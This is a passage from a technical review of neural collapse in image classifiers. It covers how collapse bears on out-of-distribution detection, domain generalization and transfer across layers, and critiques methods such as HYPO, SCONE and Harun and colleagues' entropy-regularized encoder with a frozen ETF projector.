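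The experiments are more persuasive. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on all but one domain of a benchmark, then tested them on the remaining domain. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. Office-Home has art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The table gives percent accuracy on the unseen domain.

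| Benchmark | Cross-entropy | Best of 17 other methods | HYPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Office-Home | 67.6 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 79.0 | 78.2 |

HYPO gained least on VLCS, where style differs least between domains. On PACS, features of the same class from different training domains lay closer together than under cross-entropy, as intended. However, these results compare whole training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of tighter clusters. Another method with a similar prototype loss reached 86.3% on PACS. When both methods used an optimizer that averages weights over training, the difference shrank to 0.3 points, with HYPO at 89.0% and the other method at 88.7%.

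Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 78.1% with cross-entropy to 85.2% with HYPO. This gain doesn't fit the theory, because a single training domain has no variation between domains to reduce, so something else about the loss must have helped.

### When nobody has labelled the domains

HYPO needs training images from several domains, but often the domains are mixed together and a class mostly appears with one background. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this case in *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They train a local model for each of several "environments" and assign each image to the environment whose model gives it the highest likelihood. They also learn a mask that should keep the part of the image that shows the object.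 After masking, the classes have to collapse to the same simplex ETF in every environment. Chen and colleagues report significantly better accuracy on shifted data across four datasets.

In the example with two backgrounds, the shared target forces $b = 0$ only if the environments differ in background. If the sorting placed dogs on grass and cats on sofas in every environment, a network that uses only the sofa could still meet the same target.

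In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) study collapse in deployed networks that keep updating themselves on the images they receive. They extend NC3 from class means to single images, finding that each image's feature lines up closely with the weight vector of its class. They build on this to explain why accuracy falls when the domain changes.

### The sensitive-robust dilemma

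A different conflict arises when engineers train a network to detect outliers. Outlier exposure, for example, adds OOD images to training and pushes the network's predictions on them towards equal probabilities for all classes. A noisy photograph of a dog may look more like those outliers than like clean photographs of dogs, so the network may give it a low-confidence prediction too.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this the sensitive-robust dilemma. Their theorem states that training for high uncertainty on outliers raises a lower bound on the error for shifted images of known classes. With $C$ classes,

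$$\text{error on shifted images} \;\ge\; A - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\sqrt{L - \log C} \;-\; 2d$$

Here $A$ is a constant and $L$ is the detection loss, the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's prediction. Its minimum is $\log C$, reached when the network gives every class the same probability. As training lowers $L$, the middle term shrinks and the bound rises. The quantity $d$ measures how different shifted images are from outliers for the family of networks. It is the largest amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, by which two networks' predictions can differ more on shifted images than on outliers.

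The proof follows the intuition. A low detection loss means that the predicted probabilities on outliers are nearly equal across classes. If $d$ is small, the probabilities on shifted images must be nearly equal too, which makes the cross-entropy on those images high.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that $d$ is small. For ten classes with unambiguous labels, and a family that includes a network that always gives equal probabilities, the proof gives $A = 0.8$. Suppose the family also contained a network that gave equal probabilities on outliers and near-certain, correct predictions on shifted images. These two networks agree on outliers and differ by 0.9 on shifted images, so $d$ is at least 0.9 and the bound is at most −1. Since cross-entropy is never negative, the bound is then trivial. Assuming a small $d$ therefore rules out from the start any network that does both jobs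 well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a large $d$ makes the bound trivial, but defend assuming a limited one because outliers are so diverse that some closely resemble familiar images. That is a good reason to expect a conflict over those outliers, but a weaker reason to expect one over outliers in general.

The theorem also bounds cross-entropy, not accuracy. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.19 and each of nine others 0.09 has a cross-entropy of 1.66, yet it labels the image correctly.

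Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether accuracy suffers. Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it with small ImageNet images as outliers, none of which shared a class with the test outliers. They ran a similar experiment with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and the other 800 as outliers. The shifted images were test images with added Gaussian noise. All numbers are percentages.

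| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy on noisy images | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | ImageNet-200: accuracy on noisy images | ImageNet-200: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 87.4 | 42.0 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6 | 6.6 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| Energy training (high energy on outliers) | 79.0 | 3.6 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| Prior network (Bayesian method) | 85.5 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' remedy | 88.0 | 5.9 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

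On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on outliers were much better than the softmax baseline at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they classified noisy images less accurately, by almost 15 points for outlier exposure. Their accuracy on clean images barely changed. On ImageNet-200, this tradeoff nearly disappeared, along with most of the gain in detection.

Outlier exposure raised the error on CIFAR-10 images from 23.6% to 32.4%, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. The error under a glass-like blur rose from 42% to 82%, while the error on low-contrast images fell slightly.

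The most direct evidence comes from varying the weight of the detection loss. As the weight on outlier exposure rose from 0 to 0.5, FPR95 fell from 35.2% to 5.6% and the error on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 18.5%. Energy training gave the same pattern at higher weights, but its smallest weight cut FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% at no cost in accuracy. Some of the improvement in detection is evidently free. (These error rates don't match the accuracies in the main comparison, so they are best compared only with one another.)

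### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

The remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, lets the network mark an input as unfamiliar without changing its class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$ values. Outputs of (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both predict 90% and 10%, but the first distribution is concentrated around that prediction and the second is very spread out. Zhang and colleagues call this spread distributional uncertainty.

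Fine-tuning raises the distributional uncertainty on outliers and penalizes changes in the model's predicted probabilities on them. The detector then thresholds the distributional uncertainty, which, like the energy score, can change while the predicted probabilities stay the same.

The remedy kept accuracy on noisy images at the baseline level in every setting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.0% with the remedy and 87.4% for the baseline. That gap is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is better evidence that the remedy doesn't reduce accuracy than that it improves it. The remedy detected unfamiliar inputs well, but not always best. POEM, which selects informative outliers, reached an FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, with 78.9% accuracy on noisy images.

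Zhang and colleagues also added only the penalty on changed predictions to the two older methods. With energy training, accuracy on noisy images recovered (87.5%) and FPR95 rose to just 6.2%. With outlier exposure, accuracy also recovered, but FPR95 jumped from 6.6% to 29.6%. Outlier exposure detects outliers by the model's unsure predictions on them, which the penalty discourages.

None of this depends on collapse. The theorem doesn't involve class means or within-class spread, and the damage comes from a loss on the outputs for outliers. Detectors that add a score to a finished network can't cause it, because they don't change the network's predictions. The method of Wu and colleagues might carry the same risk, because it pushes outlier features perpendicular to the weight vectors. The logits of such features are close to the biases, so their probabilities are nearly equal if the biases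 are similar.

### Learning from unlabelled mixed data

Another option is to show the network the changed images during training. A deployed classifier receives an unlabeled stream of familiar images, changed images of known classes and images of new classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) simulated this stream with a mix of 40% CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and 10% images from another dataset, such as house numbers.

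SCONE builds on an earlier method, WOODS. WOODS flags as many of the mixed images as it can while flagging only a few labelled familiar images and still classifying those accurately. The mix includes noisy dogs, so WOODS is wrongly trained to flag them too. SCONE adds a margin by requiring nearly all familiar images to have energy below a negative value $\eta$, well under the cut-off at zero. This makes their logits large, so noisy images with similar features also get large logits for the right class.

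The 2023 paper proves a version of this for two classes. Suppose the logits are $f/2$ and $-f/2$, the difference in $f$ between any two features is at most $L$ times the distance between them, and every shifted image lies within $\delta$ of a familiar image of its class. Then every shifted image gets the correct label if the margin $\eta$ is below $-\log 2 - \frac{1}{2}L\delta$. With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, a margin of −2 is enough. The paper also proves that the detector accepts every shifted image, but with these logits the energy never exceeds $-\log 2$, so the detector accepts every input, including trucks. The proof therefore supports only the claim about classification.

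With house numbers as the new classes, the results were as follows.

| Training | Noisy images in the mix | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only, energy score | no mix | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| WOODS | none | 76.4% | 1.2% |
| WOODS | 50% | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, $\eta = -10$ | 50% | 84.7% | 10.9% |

SCONE improved on the cross-entropy network in both accuracy on noisy images and FPR95 (lower is better), but there was still a trade-off between the two. Going from no margin to $\eta = -10$ raised accuracy on noisy images by 32 points, but also raised FPR95 by almost 9 points. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE classified 65.3% of noisy images correctly with an FPR95 of 27.1%, while WOODS classified 44.5% correctly with an FPR95 of 10.5%.

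The second row shows that learning to flag house numbers did not reduce WOODS's accuracy on noisy images when those images weren't in the mix. House numbers are easy to tell from noisy animals and vehicles, so $d$ is large and the theorem doesn't cover this case. WOODS did lose accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the outliers were varied ImageNet pictures. They also reran SCONE without noisy images in its training data, and it did no better than WOODS. This is consistent with SCONE's own tests, where its accuracy was 76.5% with no noisy images in the mix. SCONE's advantage comes from training on noisy images.

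*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) uses the same kind of mix to shape the features themselves. Wang and Li build a graph of images and connect two strongly if both could come from randomly cropping, blurring or recolouring the same original, or if both are labelled with the same class. The features come from the main eigenvectors of the graph's connection matrix. In practice, a network learns them through a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of connected images together and pushes those of other images apart.

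One small worked example uses sketches of angels and tigers as the labelled data, paintings of both as the changed images, and a panda as the new class. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the link between images of one class in different styles, and $\beta$ the link between different classes in one style. If $\frac{9}{8}\alpha > \beta$, each class collapses across styles. The features of the angel sketch and the angel painting point in one direction, those of the tigers point in another, and those of the panda are perpendicular to both. A linear classifier trained on the sketches then labels every painting correctly, and the panda is easy to detect. If $\frac{9}{8}\alpha < \beta$, the images group by style, and the two paintings get identical features. The panda stays far from the sketches in both cases, so in this model the relative strength of the links affects only generalization.

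On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the new classes, Wang and Li reached 86.6% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 0.13%, both better than SCONE. With texture images as the new classes, their FPR95 was lower than SCONE's (12.1% against 37.2%), but their accuracy on noisy images was also lower (81.4% against 85.6%). Their accuracy on clean images was one to two points below SCONE's. The two methods also use different detection scores, nearest neighbour and energy, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

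Both papers tested on the same type of noise used in training, and on new images from an outside dataset that was also used in training. They show that one network can achieve both detection and generalization when its training included examples of the same shifts. HYPO and Decoupled Uncertainty Learning were tested on shifts that were absent from training, which is a harder test.

### Which conflicts concern which inputs

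Losing information about breeds or other subdivisions is a problem only for new classes. A network that discards coat length can still label a sketch of a collie as a dog.

The sensitive-robust dilemma is a tradeoff between detecting new classes and correctly classifying changed images. It arises only when a model is trained on outliers, and it is worst when those outliers resemble the changed images. Weakening feature collapse wouldn't remove it.

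Insensitivity to style helps a network recognize familiar objects in a new style, but makes it worse at detecting unfamiliar objects that stand out mainly by their style. The network can't distinguish these cases by style alone, so it needs other evidence about the object.

Harun and colleagues' claim that collapse harms generalization therefore shouldn't be extended from new classes to changed images, where the HYPO results suggest, if anything, that collapse helps. The same loss could even help with changed images and hurt with new classes. HYPO's main term is close to the cosine softmax that Kornblith and colleagues tested, and its temperature of 0.1 is slightly above the 0.08 at which their frozen features did worst on car models. If HYPO's features behave similarly, they should be good for recognizing a sketched car as a car but poor for telling car models apart. However, HYPO applies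 its loss after a small extra block of layers, so the layers before that block may keep some of the detail that distinguishes the models.

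## Do detection and transfer favour different layers of the same network?

Most of the studies so far measured either detection or transfer. Harun and colleagues measured both at many layers of the same network. The layers that best detected new classes tended to have the least useful features for learning those classes.

### The correlations across layers

They trained a VGG17, a shortened VGG-19, on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At various layers they recorded NC1, the FPR95 of the energy score on images of new classes from four OOD datasets, and the error of a linear probe trained to tell those new classes apart.

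The correlation between NC1 and detection error was 0.77, and the correlation between NC1 and transfer error was −0.60. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse, so the more collapsed layers tended to have lower detection error but higher transfer error. The correlations had the same signs in a ResNet18 trained on the same classes.

Before pooling the datasets, Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors. If $E$ lists a dataset's errors at all the layers, the rescaled errors are

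$$E_N = \frac{E - \min(E)}{\max(E) - \min(E)}$$

The best layer for each dataset gets 0 and the worst gets 1. This stops hard datasets from dominating, but it also hides how much the layers differ. At two positions in a VGG17, FPR95 was 99.0% and 99.7% for aircraft models, and 48% and 98% for CIFAR-100. If these were the only two layers, they would get 0 and 1 on both datasets, although neither can detect aircraft. The correlations therefore show which layers did better, but little about how much better.

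The four datasets also add less evidence than they seem to, because each layer's NC1 depends only on the familiar images and so is the same for all four.

Harun and colleagues don't say how they obtained the logits needed to compute the energy score at intermediate layers, which don't produce them. If they fitted a new classifier head to each layer, the detection error also depends on how well that head classifies. They also don't say whether they used an ordinary VGG17 or the version they had modified to collapse in its last layers. In the modified version, the most collapsed layers also differ from the others in architecture.

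### Depth as a rival explanation

Collapse usually grows with depth, but later layers also combine information from larger parts of the image, keep less spatial detail and separate the training classes better. Any of these could improve detection or harm transfer, and detection or transfer performance would then correlate with NC1 even if collapse had no effect on it.

If five successive layers had NC1 values of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and FPR95 fell by five points from each layer to the next for a reason unrelated to collapse, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 would still be 0.93.

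Harun and colleagues also found that the entropy of the features, which measures how spread out they are, had a correlation of 0.88 with NC1 across VGG17 layers, so the same data would probably support a similar claim about entropy.

Transfer performance can't be linearly related to NC1 throughout a network. Raw pixels are far from collapsed, but a linear probe on them does badly, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that probe accuracy rises through the early layers before it falls in the tunnel. So weak collapse isn't enough for good transfer, and the negative correlation between collapse and transfer must depend partly on which layers one includes.

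One of Harun and colleagues' own networks is also an exception, a VGG17 variant with a single extra layer between its main body and its classifier. NC1 was 1.67 before this layer and 0.38 after it, yet average FPR95 over eight datasets was slightly worse after it (87.4% against 86.6%). FPR95 changed much more on some of the datasets, falling by 16 points for pet breeds and rising by 17 points for the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R.

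Separating the effects of collapse and depth requires comparing the same layer in networks that collapse to different degrees. For transfer, Kornblith and colleagues did this at the last layer by varying the temperature, and their result agrees with that of Harun and colleagues. For detection, the closest test comes from Haas and colleagues, who trained networks directly on the collapse measures. Detection improved for a few epochs and then got worse while collapse continued. Depth is therefore a more serious confound for the detection half of the claim.

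### Where intermediate layers detect better

If collapse drives detection, unfamiliar inputs should be easiest to detect in the last layers. Several studies have tested other layers, but they don't relate the results to NC1.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared layers in seven kinds of pretrained vision model, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data. Some of the models were ordinary classifiers, while others, such as CLIP, had learned to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify without a trained head by comparing an image's feature with the features of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and the detector uses the softmax probability of the best match as its score. To get a score from an intermediate layer, the researchers passed its features through the model's own final projection or head.

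For most models, the last layer was the best single layer, which agrees with Harun and colleagues. But the test is biased toward the last layer, because the final projection or head was trained on that layer's output.

Averaging the scores of several layers helped some models a lot. With a CLIP vision transformer (ViT-B/16), average FPR95 over four datasets fell from 42.3% with the last layer alone to 30.7% with a selected combination of layers. It fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on texture images but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a set of scene images. On new classes that closely resemble the familiar ones, average FPR95 fell from 85.1% to 74.8%. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the average barely changed (37.2% to 37.1%).

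They choose the combination without any OOD images. For each candidate, they compute the average score of unlabelled familiar images and pick the candidate whose scores are most concentrated. The averaging may matter more than the choice of layers, because randomly selected layers did about as well on average, though much less reliably.

Averaging scores across layers can help even when the added layer is worse than the last one. Suppose the mean scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ by 2 standard deviations in the last layer and by 1.5 in an earlier layer, and that the two layers' scores are normally distributed with independent noise. The FPR95 is about 36% for the last layer, 56% for the earlier one and 20% for their average. So the CLIP result shows that intermediate layers contain additional evidence, but not that they detect unfamiliar inputs better than the last layer.

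Supervised vision transformers, the models in this comparison most likely to show neural collapse, gained almost nothing from averaging. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that their successive layers were more alike than CLIP's, and that their early layers gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes. This study therefore gives little reason to use layers other than the last in classifiers.

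Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, get a different answer with a different score. They apply the energy formula directly to the activations of each layer, so they don't need logits. For each network, the table gives the AUROC in percent, first for the energy score on the logits and then for the best hidden layer. "Near" datasets contain classes similar to the familiar ones, and "far" datasets contain, for example, textures, digits or scenes.

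| Network and training data | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.6 → 90.3 | 91.2 → 96.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.9 → 71.6 | 79.8 → 86.1 |
| ResNet-18, 200 ImageNet classes | 82.5 → 86.7 | 90.9 → 76.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9 → 79.0 | 89.5 → 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7, CIFAR-10 | 97.4 → 87.4 | 98.9 → 99.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7, CIFAR-100 | 87.5 → 84.2 | 86.9 → 99.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7, 200 ImageNet classes | 75.0 → 78.8 | 86.5 → 93.0 |
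| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 65.2 → 85.2 | 81.7 → 94.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 79.4 | 93.9 → 96.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 88.8 → 81.4 | 87.2 → 98.0 |
| ViT-B/16, 200 ImageNet classes | 69.7 → 62.2 | 83.5 → 81.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 62.9 → 74.1 | 78.7 → 88.4 |

A hidden layer won 10 of the 12 far comparisons but only 6 of the 12 near ones. These results make the hidden layers look better than they would in practice, because Guglielmo and Masana used the OOD results, which a real detector wouldn't have, to pick the best layer and to decide whether high or low energy should count as unfamiliar. They had to decide the direction because some layers gave the OOD images lower energy than the familiar ones.

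When Guglielmo and Masana combined all the layers without it, the advantage disappeared. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a nearest-neighbour score on the list of layer energies reached an AUROC of 85.1% for near datasets and 89.0% for far ones, both lower than the logits achieved. A Mahalanobis score on the same list reached 99.1% on handwritten digits but only 66.0% on CIFAR-100. The layers evidently hold useful information, but Guglielmo and Masana consider how to choose among them an unsolved problem.

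The best layer also depended on the kind of input. For new classes, it tended to be late in the network. For CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or other corruptions, many layers beat the logits, including some of the first. The best hidden layer had a higher AUROC than the logits for all 19 kinds of corruption, and for Gaussian noise it raised the AUROC from 84.4% to 99.7%. This sensitivity is useful for noticing a dirty camera lens, but it is a drawback if the detector rejects noisy images that the classifier should still recognize.

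Two other studies favour layers before the last. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) compute class means from several successive blocks of a network and score an input by its cosine similarity to them. They report gains of up to 4.41% in AUROC and a 13.58% reduction in false positives. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) covers detectors that must flag individual pixels, such as those of an unexpected object on a road. Of the 24 layers of DINOv2, layers 16 and 21 worked best among those tested, while features from layers 1, 6 and 12 were too primitive and those from the last layer were less informative. Neural collapse is an unlikely cause of the last layer's weaker result, because DINOv2 learned without class labels and pixel-level detection needs spatial detail that labelling a whole image doesn't.

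The last layers' advantage is clearest when classifiers must detect new classes of object, as in the tests by Harun and colleagues. The advantage weakens or reverses for textures, digits and corrupted images. Collapse could explain why the last layers do better on new objects, but so could the fact that late layers represent objects while early layers represent colours and edges.

### Can one feature space serve both tasks?

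Harun and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the layer correlations, writing in their abstract that the trade-off "suggests that a single feature space cannot simultaneously achieve both tasks". They repeat this in their conference slides without "suggests", and in the paper's appendix they call it evident because ordinary networks did badly at both tasks. An ordinary VGG17, for example, had an average FPR95 of 94.9%, no better than chance, and a transfer error of 49.5%. But if the tasks conflicted, we would expect a network to do well at one and badly at the other, so failing at both shows only that these networks were poor.

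The argument from the correlations needs four premises:

1. Within a network, layers with a lower NC1 detect better and transfer worse.
2. Collapse causes this pattern.
3. A feature space has one degree of collapse, so it can't be both strongly and weakly collapsed.
4. Detection and transfer both depend on that one degree of collapse.

The correlations support premise 1 for two networks. Premise 2 is subject to the depth confound. Premise 3 is true if "degree of collapse" means NC1, since each layer has only one NC1 value. Only premise 4 fails, because a detector and a probe can use different parts of a feature.

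A single feature vector can serve both detection and transfer. Suppose its first block is one number, tightly clustered around +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and its second block contains coat length, ear shape and other details that vary within each class. A detector that uses only the first block gets all the benefit of tight clusters. A linear probe on both blocks can still tell collies from Labradors, because it can give the first block zero weight.

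Harun and colleagues' method gives a practical version of this. It takes features for transfer from the main body of the network and features for detection from a block of layers after it. Joining the two sets of features end to end gives a single feature space. A classifier head that puts zero weight on the transfer features produces the same logits as before, so the detection error is unchanged. A linear probe can likewise put zero weight on the detection features, and with enough labelled images it should do about as well as before.

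The claim is about what a single feature space can do, and it allows different directions to serve different purposes, though one could fairly object that these are really two feature spaces under one name. Training can also produce such a division. Wu and colleagues trained networks to place OOD features in directions perpendicular to the main directions of familiar features, although their aim was only detection.

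### What remains of the claim

The claim is much more plausible for scores that weight all directions equally, such as the Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest class mean. The variation that a probe needs adds noise to these scores.

For example, suppose the collapsed number has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second block has 100 independent numbers with variance 1 and the same mean for cats and dogs. A truck has 0 for its collapsed number, midway between the two classes, and its other 100 numbers look like those of any cat or dog. The truck's collapsed number is ten standard deviations from either class mean, so a detector that uses only that number always flags it. If the detector instead uses the ordinary distance over the whole vector, a cat's squared distance from its class mean averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The truck's collapsed number adds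 only 1 to its squared distance, so FPR95 is about 94%.

The Mahalanobis score does better because it divides the deviation in each direction by that direction's spread, so the collapsed number adds 100 to the score instead of 1. With 100 diverse numbers, its FPR95 is practically zero. But every extra number adds noise to the total, so FPR95 rises to about 7% with 500 diverse numbers and to over 50% with 2,000.

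Even this restricted claim assumes that trucks have ordinary values in the second block. Unfamiliar inputs often had unusual values in the residual directions that Hong Yang's group measured. If trucks also have unusual values in the second block, diversity gives the detector extra information.

The energy score that Harun and colleagues used doesn't weight all directions equally. Under NC3, variation outside the class subspace doesn't affect it, so the restricted claim doesn't apply to their detector.

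How much room a layer has for a second block depends on its width and the number of classes. A ResNet-18 with 100 classes has plenty, but in a standard vision transformer with 1,000 classes the class means may leave no direction free, in which case the two tasks would have to share directions. Even where there is room, ordinary training does little to make a network use it.

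## How can collapse be weakened in one layer and strengthened in another?

Harun and colleagues build one network with two feature spaces and control the collapse of each separately. The *encoder* $f$ is the main body of a standard network, such as VGG17 without its classifier head. The *projector* $g$ is a two-layer block after the encoder, and the classifier head $h$ turns the projector's output into logits. Training spreads out the encoder's features and tightens the projector's. Transfer uses $f(x)$, while detection and ordinary classification use the logits $h(g(f(x)))$.

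When such a network receives an image of a flower, the detector flags it using an energy score computed from the logits. A new linear classifier later learns to identify the species from the encoder's features, which the network had already computed to produce the logits.

The encoder and the head learn from the same cross-entropy loss, whose gradients pass back through the projector into the encoder. These gradients can collapse the encoder's features too, so the method needs something to counteract this.

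### Why entropy falls as clusters shrink

Harun and colleagues push back with entropy. The differential entropy of a feature with probability density $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$$

and it is larger when the feature is more spread out. For one normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $1.42 + \log\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$ the entropy is 1.42, at 0.1 it is −0.88, and at 0.01 it is −3.19. Each tenfold tightening subtracts another 2.30, so there is no lower limit.

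A layer's features are a mixture of $C$ classes, and the mixture's entropy can exceed the average entropy of the classes by at most $\log C$:

$$H\Big(\sum_k \pi_k\, p_k\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k \pi_k\, H(p_k) + \log C$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of images in class $k$, and the extra term is the most that uncertainty about the class can add to the entropy. With cats around +1 and dogs around −1, it is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The mixture's entropy is about −0.19 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about −2.49 at $\sigma = 0.01$. With 100 classes the extra term is 4.6, but it stays fixed as the classes shrink. If every class shrinks to a point, the entropy within each class goes to minus infinity, and so does the entropy of the whole layer. A loss that rewards entropy would then become infinite.

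The 2025 paper's proof of this has a gap. It assumes only that each class's distribution converges weakly to a point, which allows a vanishing share of the images to lie very far away. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the cats spreads over an interval of length $e^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ while the rest cluster around +1. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, nearly all the cats reach the same point, but the outliers add about $1/\varepsilon$ to the entropy, which can then rise without limit. The result does hold if the variance within each class goes to zero, because a normal distribution has the most entropy for a given variance. The gap matters little in practice, since NC1 describes shrinking variance and the method scales features to unit length, which rules out distant outliers.

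The result rules out only complete collapse. The encoder's distance from collapse depends on the weight of the entropy term and on the rest of the training.

### From entropy to a training penalty

Nobody knows the density $p$ of a layer's features, so Harun and colleagues estimate the entropy from the distances between features in a training batch. Take a one-dimensional feature $z_n$ in a batch of $N$, and let $r_n$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour. The interval that reaches $r_n$ to either side has length $2r_n$, so it should contain about $N \cdot 2r_n \cdot p(z_n)$ features. Setting this to one gives $-\log p(z_n) \approx \log(2Nr_n)$. The average of $-\log p$ is the entropy, which leads to the estimate

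$$H \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log(N r_n) + \log 2 + 0.577$$

The last number, Euler's constant, corrects a bias in this rough argument.

For features with $d$ dimensions, the volume around a point grows like $r_n^d$, so the sum of $\log r_n$ should carry a factor of $d$. Harun and colleagues print the one-dimensional formula. The difference is harmless for training, because a constant factor only changes how much weight the term needs. Removing the constants leaves the penalty

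$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i\rVert\Big)$$

where $\bar z$ is the encoder's feature scaled to length 1. The total loss is cross-entropy plus $0.05\,L_{\mathrm{reg}}$.

If every feature's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, the penalty is 2.30. If it is 1 away, the penalty is 0. Doubling all the distances lowers the penalty by 0.69, whatever they were before, and so lowers the total loss by about 0.035. The penalty pushes close pairs apart much more strongly than distant ones, because the slope of $-\log r$ is $-1/r$, which is −10 at a distance of 0.1 and −1 at a distance of 1.

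Harun and colleagues scale the features to unit length because a few very long features can distort the distances. The scaling also prevents the network from lowering the penalty by multiplying every feature by ten, which would leave NC1 unchanged.

The penalty doesn't use labels, so the cross-entropy loss has to keep the classes apart. Suppose a batch contains two cats and two dogs, with features on a circle of radius 1. If the cats are 0.1 apart and the dogs are 0.1 apart on the opposite side, the penalty is 2.30. If the four features lie at the corners of a square, each nearest neighbour is $\sqrt2$ away and the penalty is −0.35. It is −0.35 whether the two cats occupy neighbouring corners or opposite ones, although no straight line separates cats from dogs in the second arrangement.

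Whether the penalty weakens collapse therefore depends on which images are nearest neighbours. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes has about five images per class, and less than 1% of images are the only one from their class. When clusters are tight, an image's nearest neighbour is usually from the same class, and the penalty pushes the two apart. With 1,000 classes, about 60% of the images in such a batch would be the only one from their class, so the penalty would often push apart images from different classes instead. A larger batch, or one with several images from each chosen class, would probably fix this.

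The penalty also rewards any kind of difference between images. In the breed example, an encoder could spread the dogs out by coat length, which helps a later classifier tell collies from Labradors, or by photo brightness, which doesn't. Transfer experiments are the only way to find out whether the spread is useful.

### A projector with fixed weights

Harun and colleagues fill the projector's two layers with simplex ETF matrices and never update them. They use the standard formula $M^\star$, with the layer's width $D$ in place of the number of classes. With $D = 3$ the matrix is

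$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.816 & -0.408 & -0.408\\ -0.408 & 0.816 & -0.408\\ -0.408 & -0.408 & 0.816\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row has length 1, and the cosine between any two rows is −0.5, so the rows point 120 degrees apart. The matrix subtracts a vector's average from each entry and multiplies the result by 1.22. For example, it turns (2, 1, 0), whose average is 1, into (1.22, 0, −1.22). At $D = 512$ the diagonal entries are 0.999 and the others about −0.002, so the matrix is almost the identity.

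Multiplying features by a matrix like that preserves nearly all the distances between them, so it can hardly pull images of one class together. Any collapse has to come from elsewhere. The projector expands 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero (a ReLU), and reduces the result to 512. The last two steps can remove variation. Because the projector's weights can't change, the encoder has to adapt to them. It can arrange its features so that the projector preserves the differences between classes but loses those within a class.

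Harun and colleagues also justify fixing the projector as a simplex ETF from the start by noting that class means in collapsed layers converge to this structure in ordinary training (NC2), and that earlier work fixed such layers as ETFs without reducing accuracy. But they don't address the difference between the ETF in NC2, which is formed by the 100 class means, and the projector's, which is formed by hundreds of weight vectors that don't correspond to classes. The paper's formal proposition covers only the entropy penalty, so the evidence that a frozen ETF strengthens collapse is experimental. In their tests, a frozen projector had a lower NC1 than a trainable one.

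The square formula also doesn't fit the rectangular layers, and the paper doesn't explain how the formula was adapted. The layer that expands 512 numbers to 2,048 has rank at most 512. Its 512 columns can form a simplex ETF, but its 2,048 rows can't, because they would need 2,047 dimensions.

To improve transfer in supervised learning, other researchers have trained a projector during pretraining and taken features from the layer before it. Harun and colleagues also take features from before the projector, but they want the projector itself to be bad for transfer.

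### Normalization and label smoothing

Three further choices support this division of labour.

*L2 normalization* of the projector's output is meant to strengthen collapse, as it did for Haas and colleagues. It also prevents the energy score from using the output's length, although their follow-up found that length before normalization was a good signal for detection.

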